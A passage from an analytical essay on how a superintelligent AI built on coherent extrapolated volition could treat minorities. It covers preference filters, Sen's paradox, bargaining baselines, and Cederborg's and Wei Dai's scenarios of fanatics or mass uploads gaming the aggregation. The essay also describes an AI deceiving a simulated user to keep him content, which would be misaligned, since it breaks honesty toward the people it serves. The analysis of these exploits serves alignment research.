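A rule that always gives the answer 80% of raters prefer would also let those raters decide how the other 20% should live. Counting the strength of people's wishes helps a little, but a large enough majority still outweighs the minority. The programmers could respond by leaving certain wishes out of the calculation, or by limiting what the calculation may decide, as a right does. In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin called the first an input filter and the second an output filter.

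### Leaving out wishes about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for filtering wishes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separated personal preferences, about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He thought that equal consideration and respect required a decision-maker to ignore external preferences, because including them amounts to double counting (BLTC Research, *Preference*).

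One of his examples is a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. If everyone votes, the pool wins by 55 to 45. More people would use the theatre, but the theatregoers lose because fewer people admire them. In a harsher example, citizens want scarce medicine to go to a white patient even though a black patient needs it more. If their wish counts, the black patient goes without because other people think less of him.

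Dworkin's filter would solve a problem that none of the multipliers in the earlier calculations solved. When 99 people mildly want to harm the hundredth, the filter excludes their wish because it is external. The victim's objection therefore prevails, and it would still prevail if eight billion people wanted the harm.

However, the filter would also exclude kind preferences. Under CEV(group), an outsider's only protection is the insiders' concern for that person, which is an external preference. If the programmers excluded it, the ten insiders' AI would give outsiders nothing. Yudkowsky's selfish majority would also find it easier to permit the torture of newly created minds, because the 20% who object are concerned about what happens to somebody else, and the filter would exclude their objections.

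In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter that would exclude only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that a person who feels ill will remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of their personality should not be counted. His filter would keep the insiders' kindness, but also some wishes that minorities have good reason to fear. For example, a believer might want to stop his neighbours' marriage for the good of their souls, without feeling any malice. Harsanyi would apparently count that wish, although Dworkin would ignore it.

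Neither filter stops people who simply want what the minority has. The sceptic of 2012 imagined 99% of people killing the other 1% for fun and profit. Harsanyi's filter excludes the wish to kill for fun, but the wish for profit is an ordinary personal preference. If 99 people each want a share of the victim's land with strength 0.02, their wishes add up to 1.98 and outweigh the victim's objection. The definition of a personal preference is also too broad, since a man who wants to beat his neighbour has a wish about what he himself does. The programmers could call a wish external whenever fulfilling it means taking or doing something that another person is entitled to. But they would then need a list of what people are entitled to, which is already a set of rights.

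Dworkin argued for rights on related grounds. A white student may want white classmates partly out of prejudice and partly because he expects to feel more comfortable, and a ballot can't separate the two motives. Dworkin therefore wanted rights to take away from the majority those decisions that prejudice would probably settle. An AI that could inspect people's minds might separate their motives much better than a ballot can, so this reason for rights is weaker under CEV. The case of the people who want the victim's land is a stronger reason, because inspecting their minds would reveal no prejudice, only a desire for land.

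### Does extrapolation launder enough?

CEV already filters its inputs in one way, since each person's volition should include only the desires that they would want it to include. This excludes Fred's hatred of Steve, because Fred would not want it included. But the filter would not exclude a hatred that someone would want to keep.

Harsanyi did not think that was enough. He too wanted to count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. This is close to the individual part of CEV. But he thought some true preferences might still be antisocial, and he excluded those separately.

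Yudkowsky considered a second filter of this kind, which would extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He argued that the programmer's judgement that compassion is good and hatred bad comes from a human mind, and that extrapolation already takes such judgements into account as part of people's wish to be better. He preferred to rely on people's ability to make the judgement rather than on one programmer's guess.

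This is a reasonable worry about a filter written by hand. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, but a freed slave may have excellent reasons to resent his former owner. If the AI ignored his resentment, it might also ignore his wish to see the owner lose power. But Yudkowsky's alternative helps a minority only if most people would consider their own hostility a fault. Cappelen and colleagues found that asking people to do what was morally right hardly reduced their favouritism, so many people may approve of their own favouritism.

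### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found that rights can conflict with collective wishes even when everyone agrees, although the usual fear is that a majority will override a minority. He began with matters so private that a person ought to decide them alone. For example, a community should let you choose the colour of your own walls even if most people would prefer them white, and let you sleep on your belly even if most people think you must sleep on your back.

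His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to its influence. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the idea of Prude having to delights him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

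Suppose each man has one small right, the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does. Suppose also that society follows the *Pareto principle*, which requires it to prefer one option to another if everybody does.

| Choice | Who settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it, or nobody does | Prude | Nobody reads it |
| Lewd reads it, or nobody does | Lewd | Lewd reads it |
| Prude reads it, or Lewd does | Both, since they agree | Prude reads it |

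The economics website Econlib points out that these results form a circle. Nobody reading is better than Prude reading, Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, and Lewd reading is better than nobody reading. Whichever option the AI chooses, it breaks a rule. If it gives the book to Prude, it overrides his right not to read it. If it gives the book to Lewd, both men would prefer that Prude had it. If it throws the book away, it overrides Lewd's right to read it.

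The conflict depends on Prude not getting what he most wants, which is for nobody to read the book. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes an account that describes Prude reading it as both men's first preference, but Prude agrees with Lewd only that he should be the one to read it if one of them must. An AI looking for coherence could make the same mistake. If it asked only which man should read the book, it would find that they agree, and could force the book on someone who would rather leave it alone.

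Dworkin's filter removes this conflict. If the AI ignores each man's wishes about the other, Prude wants only not to read the book and Lewd wants only to read it, so both are satisfied when Lewd gets it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should also be able to trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd gave up his claim to it, and both would then have used their rights rather than lost them. This trade is fair if Prude is free to refuse. It would be unfair for a woman to have to sign away her right to stay in her village because her neighbours will otherwise burn down her house. She needed that right to be secure before the bargaining started.

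Sen thought that liberty might depend less on the rules for combining wishes than on people developing values that respect each other's personal choices. Optimists about CEV expect extrapolation to produce such values. If it does, nosy preferences would fade and Sen's paradox would seldom arise. Otherwise, the programmers must choose between guaranteeing each person a small amount of freedom and always doing what everybody prefers.

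### A weight or a limit

The programmers could give the AI a reason to respect minorities without giving minorities a right. Suppose the AI adds up everyone's wishes and subtracts a penalty for each person whose rights a plan would violate:

maximize Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*) − *λV*(*x*)

Here *x* is a plan, *u*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly person *i* favours or opposes it, *V*(*x*) is the number of people whose rights it would violate, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. If rights are meant in the strict sense, the AI still maximizes Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*), but only among plans that violate no one's rights (*V*(*x*) = 0).

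A large enough group can outweigh any finite penalty for violating a right, but no number of people can outweigh a strict limit. Suppose violating one person's right counts as much as a thousand full-strength wishes against the harm. The victim's own objection raises the total to 1,001. A city of a little over 50,000 people would outweigh that if each wanted the harm with strength 0.02. A larger penalty would only raise the number of people needed.

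Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation. He cites Dworkin, who treats rights as trumps, and Robert Nozick, who called them side-constraints on what may be done in pursuit of a goal. Gabriel doubts that programmers could easily make a powerful AI respect rights. A machine that learns by maximizing a reward fits most naturally with moral theories that also maximize something. Designers can add constraints, but they must specify them completely in advance, and the systems tend to satisfy them only approximately.

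Risk makes it harder to fix minority rights in advance, because almost any large action has some chance of violating someone's rights. An AI that had to avoid every such chance could take almost no large actions. The programmers might therefore let it impose a risk of up to one in a million on each person. A project that exposed all eight billion people to that risk would then be permissible, although it would violate the rights of about 8,000 of them on average. Rights that were meant to hold however many people wanted to override them would depend on a numerical threshold, and people who wanted to harm a minority might look for many small actions that each stayed below it.

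Nozick's constraints also restrict only the person who acts. An AI bound by them would not kill a member of a minority, but it would have no duty to stop the neighbours from doing so. A persecuted minority needs the AI to have that duty as well, and the AI might have to interfere with many people to carry it out.

### The bill of rights in the 2004 essay

Christian Rovner's remark about a minority having power over themselves came from his discomfort with CEV. That discomfort began with Yudkowsky's remarks about a disenfranchised 20% and about throwing away his one chance to free everybody. Rovner could not at first say what was wrong with Yudkowsky's remarks, but when pressed, he said he worried that nothing in the procedure ruled such outcomes out.

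Yudkowsky asked how an AI could know what an inalienable right was. He argued that it would have to ask Rovner, because Rovner's sense that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks exists in his mind and is not written down anywhere else. If most extrapolated people did not share that sense, their view might prevail. Yudkowsky saw no way to prevent this without in effect taking over the world. He thought the programmers could appoint a Last Judge with an off switch, but that fixing the result beforehand would make the procedure a farce.

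Yudkowsky's objection to taking over the world comes from his thought experiment about careful al-Qaeda programmers. He argues that a programmer should follow only advice he would want his enemies to follow in his place. If he may write in the rights that seem obvious to him, his enemies may do the same, and their list would be different.

But this test does not clearly rule out every right. The al-Qaeda programmers and the atheist would each have had reason to fear being in the minority in the other's AI. Each could sensibly ask the other to promise that no majority would kill a minority or exclude it from later decisions. They would probably disagree about a right to leave Islam. The test therefore favours a very short list of rights over a long one.

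Programmers also impose their own choices when they write no rights into the procedure. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, and that how it is done may have huge effects. Someone has to decide that the base includes infants but not chimpanzees, and that each person counts equally. A rule against killing minorities would restrict the future less than those choices do, and would leave most of it open.

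He guessed that the procedure's successor would have the missing rights built in, as a bill of rights "ruling out deadly darknesses". People might impose it on every later system, even against their own future wishes. He expected the majority to say afterwards that the first procedure should never have made those rights subject to a vote. He accepted this criticism in advance because he did not think he was wise enough to choose the rights. He said that if he wrote down ten, he would get "at least three Wrong".

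But the extrapolated majority would have to write the bill, and it might already have used the first round to exclude the people who most needed it. A cruel majority would not write one at all. Since a decent majority would protect the minority anyway, the bill is most useful when people are decent in the first round and want to bind themselves in case they become less so.

The estimate of three errors in ten is a better argument against fixing a long list of rights than against fixing a single one. If each of ten rights had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be less than 3%, but any one of them would probably be correct. A right not to be killed seems more likely than average to be correct, and a right to keep all one's property much less likely. Some mistakes would also entrench an injustice. The framers of the US Constitution, for example,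 barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

### Which steps can people undo?

Permanence was also Yudkowsky's main reason for starting with a collective procedure, because he thought people could move from a collective volition to separate ones but not back. He told Rovner that he would prefer to start with individuals if only the reverse move were possible. He also conceded that, even given this argument, he was wrong to build a procedure that allowed coercion if libertarianism was correct.

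However, people can separate from the collective procedure only if enough extrapolated volitions agree to let them. A majority that wanted to leave others alone would agree, but people who needed to escape from the majority would still need its permission.

A choice of separate volitions could also be reversed if the programmers allowed any change that every individual volition agreed to. This would rarely help with eight billion people. Even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, about eight would object on average, and the chance that nobody did would be about one in 3,000.

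*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) takes the individual approach much further. Yampolskiy divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity's values into learning each person's values, combining them and building a system that acts on them. He thinks the values may be impossible to combine without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he would skip the second step. A superintelligence would give each person a separate simulated universe and continually adjust it to what he calls their personal CEV. People could live there as digital copies, or keep their biological bodies while robots looked after them. Two or more people could share a universe if they found values that satisfied them all, and any of them could leave through a "divorce" option.

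This would give a persecuted minority an escape. Gay people in a hostile country could live without hostile neighbours, and would not have to persuade anybody first. A religious community could share one universe on its own terms.

External preferences, however, are about real people. Yampolskiy claims that his arrangement is strictly better for everyone who does not value making things worse for others, but much of the conflict over minorities comes from people who do value that. A father who wants his daughters to obey him does not want obedient copies. If he forgot he was in a simulation, as Yampolskiy suggests people probably should, he might never notice the difference. His wish would still go unfulfilled, just as a convincing picture of a diamond would not have satisfied Fred's volition for the box that contained the diamond. The AI would have to deceive the father to keep him content.

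That might be very good for his daughters, but it protects them because somebody has decided beforehand that their wish to be free outweighs his wish to control them. Separate universes would require other decisions in advance. One weakness Yampolskiy lists in the proposal is that people who want to deny others self-determination might sabotage those others' universes. He also worries about the superintelligence that would still run the physical world and allocate resources. Before anyone moved in, the programmers would have to write rules that prevent intrusion, divide computing power fairly and guarantee a way to leave.

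It would also need a rule about simulated people. A universe might let its owner be a king or a "malevolent actor" among characters who only seem to be conscious. If some of them were conscious, each universe could contain a persecuted population, ruled by someone whose every wish the AI was trying to satisfy.

Yudkowsky's warning against steps that people cannot undo also applies to the collective procedure. People can repeal a mistaken right if the programmers have left them a way to do so, but they cannot bring back a minority that the majority has killed, and the majority may have no reason to restore the votes of people it has excluded. The warning is therefore a reason to include a few provisional rights, as well as a reason to avoid a permanent bill of rights. The programmers would still have to decide who could repeal the provisional rights. If a simple majority could, the protection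 would be weak, and if every minority had to consent, any one of them could block a repeal.

### How confident must the programmers be?

In the 2012 discussion on LessWrong, the optimist thought it very likely that humanity's extrapolated volition would favour principles such as non-interference. The sceptic replied that the more confident someone was that the result would have some property, the more willing they should be to hard-code that property, which would make the AI's task easier.

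The optimist answered that fixing minority rights beforehand would take far more certainty than he had about anything he believed. Someone can be 95% sure of a forecast and still not want to make it a permanent law. But the sceptic could fairly reply that without such a law, the minority's safety depends on the same uncertain forecast.

A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed right is one that a correct extrapolation would endorse. Let *f* be the chance that, in such a case, the actual first run would fail to protect it. *L* is the loss if it does fail, and *C* is the cost of writing in a right that turns out to be mistaken. Writing it in is worthwhile when

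*p* × *f* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *p* is 95% and *f* is 10%, the right is worth writing in whenever the loss would be more than about half the harm done by a mistake. If *f* is only 0.1%, the loss would have to be more than fifty times that harm. Someone who trusted the procedure completely would set *f* at zero and never write in a right, however sure they were that it was correct. Confidence in the result therefore doesn't settle the matter, as the sceptic supposed, because confidence in the procedure matters too.

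The optimist's position was weak here because he had admitted that the programmers might not have the ideal procedure, which was partly why he preferred to start with a trusted group. If the procedure might fail and the rest of humanity had no say in it, they would have even more reason to want a safeguard.

Fixing a right in advance is also easier to justify if people can repeal it later. With Yudkowsky's own error rate of three in ten and *f* at 10%, the loss would have to be more than four times the harm from a mistaken right to justify fixing it. If people could repeal a mistaken right early enough to avoid nine-tenths of that harm, a loss less than half as large as the full harm would be enough. For a right not to be killed, the loss is about as large as a loss can be, and the chance that the right is mistaken is probably well below 30%.

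### What counts as interference?

The sceptic of 2012 wanted to fix a principle of non-interference in advance, but other contributors soon found that it left much unsettled. One pointed out that an AI that never intervened would have to let people suffer the worst things imaginable, even if it could easily prevent them. The sceptic explained that he meant that people should not interfere with one another. If somebody asked for protection from an attacker, the AI would usually uphold the principle by stepping in. It might also warn people before they did something they would regret, and then usually leave the decision to them.

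That version is much better for minorities, but it needs a definition of interference. A counterfeiter has no direct contact with most of the people he harms, but he takes value from everyone who holds the currency. Parents interfere with their children every day, and the AI would need to step in to protect some children from their parents. A couple whose wedding offends the whole village has done nothing to the villagers, although many of them would disagree. The sceptic came to accept that non-interference could not be the only rule, and that the programmers would need other principles that added up to a complete ethical system. Yudkowsky's reason for not trying to specify such principles in advance is similar.

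Enforcing the rule also raises a privacy problem. To guarantee that nobody tortures a simulated person, the AI must know what every sufficiently powerful computer is doing. To protect a child whose birth nobody has reported, it must find out that the child exists. The sceptic imagined future people with minds the size of asteroids, each able to simulate everyone alive in 2012. The AI would have to know all their thoughts, leaving them no privacy. He concluded that guaranteeing the rule everywhere would require universal surveillance.

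Another contributor suggested a less intrusive inspection. The AI could send a small program that would examine a mind, report only whether it was safe, and then destroy itself. The sceptic thought these predictions would become less accurate over time, so the AI would have to repeat the inspections. He also thought even a small chance of missing a dangerous rival AI might be too high. He suggested that the AI could also publicly commit itself never to reveal what it saw.

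Minorities would have particular reason to want that commitment to hold. Records of where people worship or whom they love have helped persecutors before. If a later majority rewrote the AI, that majority could gain the records and the means of watching people. A right against interference would be safer if the AI destroyed evidence as soon as it had checked it, an option the sceptic also considered.

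### Keeping some limits against extrapolated wishes

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for a few limits that would hold even against extrapolated wishes. They want AI's objective to be competence, meaning that it solves people's actual problems, and its constraints to be accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values would guide the AI only within those bounds.

Kazeev and Phan's clearest example is a helpful lie. A patient may take a medicine more reliably if the AI exaggerates how well it works, and an AI that counted honesty as one good among others would learn to lie whenever the benefit was large enough. If a CEV showed that idealized humanity approved of such lies, an AI that followed it would tell them, but Kazeev and Phan would still forbid them. They argue that almost any set of goals needs the constraints to succeed, and compare them to Rawls's *primary goods*,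 which people want whatever else they want.

This defence does not extend easily to minorities, because many sets of goals can be achieved while a small group suffers. Kazeev and Phan clearly want to protect such groups. They cite a report that 67 countries still criminalize consensual sex between people of the same sex, and they do not want AI to endorse caste segregation or domestic violence. But they use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, not that the rules are just. A state could ban a religion, apply the ban to all its citizens, and be accurate and honest about it. They also say that values such as gender roles cannot be checked against any external standard, and the same seems true of a right to live as a gay person. Defenders of that right would have to argue for it on moral grounds, and expect to face Yudkowsky's question about whose morality it was.

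The constraints are also easier to satisfy in an assistant than in an AI that governs the world. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a way to satisfy them, since a system that declines a request violates none of the constraints. But refusing a request from a family whose neighbours are breaking down the door does not protect the family.

They accept that constraints need revision, and that complete honesty is utopian as long as users can leave a strict assistant for a more obliging one. They would publish each version of the constraints with its reasons and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it. Minorities could use such a process to correct a bad list of rights before anyone switched on a CEV. They could keep correcting it afterwards only if the programmers had built that power into the initial dynamic.

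## Could protection for minorities give power to a hostile minority?

A bargaining rule might avoid the need to choose minority rights in advance, because a threatened group could secure its safety by conceding questions it cared about less. But some bargaining rules also reward people who want to hurt others. The rule Arbital suggested for CEV was one of them, though for years nobody seems to have noticed.

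### A parliament of imaginary delegates

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliamentary model for a single person who does not know which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who gave 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, called the model a metaphor that left a few details open but seemed to get things roughly right.

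In an ordinary parliament, the egoists would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief takes absolute power away from a bare majority, and because no lottery takes place, a less popular option can't win by chance.

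For CEV, people take the place of theories. Suppose 80 people and a minority of 20 disagree about whether the minority may keep its religion and about how to use a distant galaxy. Each member of the minority values keeping the religion at 10, while each of the 80 values stopping it at 1. Getting their way about the galaxy is worth 2 to each member of the minority and 6 to each of the 80. In a simple vote, the 80 win on both questions, gaining 7 each, and have no need to negotiate.

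If the 80 expect a lottery, their 80% chance of getting everything is worth 5.6 to each of them. They do better to leave the religion alone and take the galaxy for certain, which is worth 6. The minority also gains, since secure freedom of religion is worth 10 to each member and the lottery only 2.4. All 100 delegates then vote for the same package. Arbital's prediction that a few determined vegans could protect animals relied on this kind of trade.

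### Cederborg's objection

If the delegates cannot agree, each votes for whatever the person they represent most wants. They then expect the AI to carry out the wishes of one person picked at random. This random-dictator outcome is the *negotiation baseline*, which is what each side expects if bargaining fails. It determines how much each side can demand.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve this, so they are not bluffing. But they would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a near certainty of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment might bring it about, so they agree to vote for the lesser punishment, which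 wins by a landslide.

The lesser punishment may still be appalling. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for a quadrillion subjective years. The heretics accept this only because a superintelligence could think of something far worse.

In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky gave the argument in numbers. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, and that any other dictator would create a future worth +1. An ordinary person's baseline is then

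0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Getting nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better, so the majority would let the hostile 1% have all the resources in the universe in exchange for a promise to do no harm.

A worse hell makes the majority accept worse terms. If the hell is worth −10,000, the baseline falls to −99.01, and ordinary people's delegates would vote for a guaranteed punishment worth −99, almost as bad as the hell in Yudkowsky's example. The fanatics would agree as long as they valued it more than a hundredth as much as the punishment they wanted.

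Yudkowsky accepted the objection and called it more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone "not smart enough to reliably see this point and scream about it", possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought unaided humans probably should not try to implement it, however much time they had to deliberate.

If the programmers drop the imaginary lottery and let the majority rule, Cederborg points out, any solid majority can do anything it likes to everyone else. If they keep the lottery, the people who most want to hurt others gain the most. He compares two animal-rights activists who sound alike in a debate. One wants animals to stop suffering, while the other wants people who eat meat to suffer for it. The second has far more bargaining power in the parliament, although Arbital was referring to the first.

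A minority can also suffer without any majority hating it. In another of Cederborg's cases, half the heretics are willing to convert, and the fanatics spare them in return for their votes to punish the other half. Most people who vote for the punishment have nothing against the victims and are only protecting themselves.

### Could the fanatics be too few to matter?

Some readers of Cederborg's post doubted that anyone would still want eternal torture after extrapolation. Others thought that true fanatics were too rare to matter much. One participant in a later exchange cited survey answers that make the first view less secure. Over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20% would take a punch so that someone they disliked received two. Answering a questionnaire has no consequences, and people may agree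 just to sound tough, but Yudkowsky's example requires only one person in a hundred to be sincere.

The rarity of hostile people helps only if their hell is not too bad. If a fraction *p* of the population is hostile, the good future is worth 1 and the hell is worth −*H*, an ordinary person's baseline is (1 − *p*) − *pH*. This falls below zero when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *H*), or one person in 101 when *H* is 100. For a single fanatic among eight billion people to push the baseline below zero, the hell would have to be about eight billion times as bad as the good future is good. When fanatics are very rare, Cederborg's argument therefore depends on a question about human psychology, which is whether people's fear of suffering grows that far.

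Capping the strength of each wish would not help, though an AI that adds wishes together may have to do it. Each delegate compares outcomes only on the scale of the person it represents, and shrinking that scale shrinks the good outcomes along with the bad ones. It would help if future minds could feel happiness as intense as their worst suffering, as one reader expected of minds designed for their own welfare. If the hell were worth only −1, the baseline would be 0.98, and the majority would give up at most 2% of the future to avoid it. But the first calculation would use the volitions of people with ordinary human minds.

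Another reader argued that a well-designed CEV should never reward threats. People who ignore a blackmailer take away his reason to blackmail them, since carrying out the threat leaves him worse off. This doesn't work on fanatics who want the punishment for its own sake and would rather inflict it than accept concessions to stop.

The programmers could instead exclude fanatics from the base, and one reader thought this would be fine because so few people would defend them. But someone would have to decide who was a fanatic, and small sects with unpopular beliefs would have good reason to fear that decision. The protection for minorities would also still give the greatest advantage to the most hostile people who remained.

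### Sharing the gains from agreement

The baseline shows the worst terms the majority would accept, but a bargaining rule may give it something better. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of everybody's gains over the baseline:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

Here *u*ᵢ is how much person *i* values the outcome, and *d*ᵢ is what they would get if the talks failed. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule selects an outcome where everyone gains something whenever one is available. Multiplying all of one person's values by ten does not change which outcome ranks first, so nobody gets more by having stronger feelings about everything.

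To apply this to Yudkowsky's example, take 99 ordinary people and one hostile person. If the ordinary people keep a share *s* of the future's resources, each values the result at *s*. Suppose the hostile person values inflicting hell at 1, owning everything at 0.5 and an ordinary person's dictatorship at 0. Their baseline is then 0.01, and the rule chooses the *s* that maximizes

(*s* − *d*)⁹⁹ × (0.5(1 − *s*) − 0.01)

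where *d* is an ordinary person's baseline. The last column of the table shows what happens if failed talks instead leave everybody with zero.

| Value of hell to its victims | An ordinary person's baseline | Hostile person's share, random dictator | Hostile person's share, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | 3% | 1% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12% | 1% |
| −5,000 | −49.01 | 52% | 1% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% | 1% |

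At −100, the hostile person gets three times an equal share, which is far less than everything. Yudkowsky's result describes the most the majority could be forced to give up, while Nash's rule divides the benefit of avoiding hell between the two sides. But this protection disappears as the hell gets worse. At −100,000, the rule would give the hostile person everything, and it would also allow a punishment worth −1 to each of the other 99 if that made the hostile person about a tenth more satisfied.

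Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a random-dictator baseline for its original purpose of helping one person decide between moral theories. The baseline is much less dangerous there than in CEV(humanity), because most people give no credence to a theory on which everyone else ought to suffer. CEV(humanity) must give a delegate to every living person, including anyone who holds such a theory.

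### Other baselines

The zero baseline in the table roughly represents a world where nobody builds a superintelligence if talks fail. Hostile people then cannot use hell as a threat in the talks, and the other 99% are much safer. But a person can still benefit from being spiteful under this baseline. One reader of Cederborg's work imagined nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that can make twenty cakes. Each heretic only wants cake. The fanatic wants cake too, but he minds each cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own.

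Without the fanatic's resentment, Nash's rule would give everyone two cakes. With it, an equal division would leave him worse off than if nobody got any cakes, because he would get two and resent the heretics' eighteen. The rule therefore gives him eleven cakes and each heretic one. He gets more than five times an equal share because he resents what the others get.

A baseline without AI also gives little protection to people whose lives would be worst without it. A prisoner in a labour camp would otherwise stay there, so almost any offer would improve her life, while the commandant would lose his power over her if she were freed. A stricter proposal would allow the AI to make only changes that left nobody worse off than without a superintelligence. This would stop the AI from hurting the prisoner further, but it would also let the commandant veto her release.

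Cederborg thinks the strict version would probably permit nothing. Suppose one man would rather have no AI than one that fails in its duty to punish heretics, and nothing offered in return will change his mind. If even one heretic objects to being punished, no change is acceptable to both of them. A reader suggested comparing each plan with an AI that exists but does nothing, so that the man could no longer object to its existence. Cederborg replied that someone else might believe an AI that does nothing cannot be wicked, and so object only once it acted. One such person among billions would be enough to block every plan, even one to free the prisoner from the camp, who has no part in the religious dispute.

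Under a baseline of present power, each party would instead fall back on what it could enforce for itself. This protects governments, companies and anyone else strong enough to sabotage the project, and gives them a reason to join it peacefully. It also protects the majority against weak fanatics. If the hostile 1% had only a 0.01% chance of getting their way, an ordinary person's baseline in Yudkowsky's example would be about 0.99. If they controlled a government and had a 10% chance, that baseline would be −9.1.

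A baseline that reflects what each party can enforce leaves persecuted people more exposed than an equal lottery would, because they usually have much less power than their persecutors. A commenter on Cederborg's post noted that a strong party might prefer to kill the minority that most disagreed with it and negotiate with whoever was left. Under such a baseline, that option counts in the strong party's favour.

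The third possibility is to guarantee everyone a minimum that they keep even if the talks fail. In the cake example, the fanatic's advantage shrinks as this minimum rises.

| What happens if the talks fail | Each heretic gets | The fanatic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets any cake | 1 | 11 |
| The fanatic keeps the half of the cakes he controls | 1.1 | 10 |
| Everyone gets one cake | 1.5 | 6.5 |
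| Everyone gets two cakes | 2 | 2 |

A guaranteed minimum protects people whom everyone else dislikes, because they can refuse any deal that leaves them with less. It could secure the woman's place in her village before her neighbours began to negotiate. It also protects the fanatic, who loses only the extra cakes he would have gained through his resentment.

But the minimum protects only those who receive it, and only in the matters it covers. Artificial people created later would have no guaranteed minimum unless the programmers had provided for them. A minority with guaranteed food and shelter might still have to bargain for its schools and temples. The programmers would have to decide what the minimum included, so they would face most of the choices about rights that the bargaining was supposed to avoid.

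### A say over wishes about oneself

By 2025, Cederborg was arguing that the random dictator was only one symptom of a problem shared by many proposals. He says the problem affects every AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV and an AI that follows majority votes. Billions of other people decide such an AI's preferences about each person, so an individual has no particular reason to expect that it will want to help rather than harm them.

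He thinks this could be worse than an AI that is indifferent to people. An indifferent AI might kill someone to use their atoms, but one with the goal of hurting them would target whatever they cared about most. Better engineering would not reduce this danger, because it arises when the programmers succeed in building exactly what they intended.

Cederborg proposes a remedy that applies to everyone equally. The AI would count a preference about a person only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of counting it. The AI would therefore ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so they could not trade it for a lesser punishment. It would also ignore the fanatic's resentment of other people's cakes, and he would get two like everybody else.

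Unlike Dworkin's filter, this rule keeps kind wishes. When a wish is hard to classify, it also lets the person the wish is about decide whether it counts. One singer may be glad to have the AI count her fans' wish that she perform again, while another may want to be left alone.

However, the exception for well-being has the same weakness as Harsanyi's filter, because the AI would still count the believer's wish to stop his neighbours' marriage for the good of their souls. Minorities would be safer if the AI needed the couple's approval even when a wish is meant for their good, but it might then have to ignore parents who wanted to keep a small child away from a cliff.

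It is also hard to define when a preference is about a particular person. Someone can demand that the world's most powerful AI be virtuous, and add that no virtuous AI would let heretics go free. The demand is formally about the AI, but it would condemn the heretics as surely as a demand about them. Cederborg raises this problem against a rival proposal to remove only the wish that others suffer, and his own rule needs a definition that solves it. The definition must also not be too broad. A woman's wish that her violent husband be locked out of the house concerns him as well as her, and he would not approve of counting it.

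Cederborg calls influence of this kind necessary but far from sufficient. It would not stop people who merely wanted a minority's land. The rule, as he states it, also covers only the people whose preferences the AI takes as its starting point, so under CEV(group) insiders would gain a veto over wishes about themselves, while outsiders would still depend on derived respect. He accepts that an AI with this rule would no longer simply carry out a group's will, and thinks that essentially every individual should want this.

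### Gaining votes by making copies

A hostile person might also turn himself into a majority. In "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit" (2010), a short story on LessWrong, Wei Dai imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is losing the race to build a superintelligence. A week before his rivals are due to start CEV, he realizes that it will give equal weight to every human, surely including *uploads* (minds copied from a brain into a computer). If he makes a trillion copies of himself, the rest of humanity will have less than 1% of the total weight.

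He has room to store only a few hundred separate uploads. But a trillion nearly identical uploads compress to little more than the size of one, so he puts them all into a single archive. He first gives each one a slightly different experience, in case CEV counts identical copies as one person.

Dr. Evil would need far fewer copies under the parliamentary model. If hell is worth −100 to an ordinary person, about 80 million hostile copies among eight billion other people would lower that person's baseline to zero, at which point the majority would be willing to give up everything.

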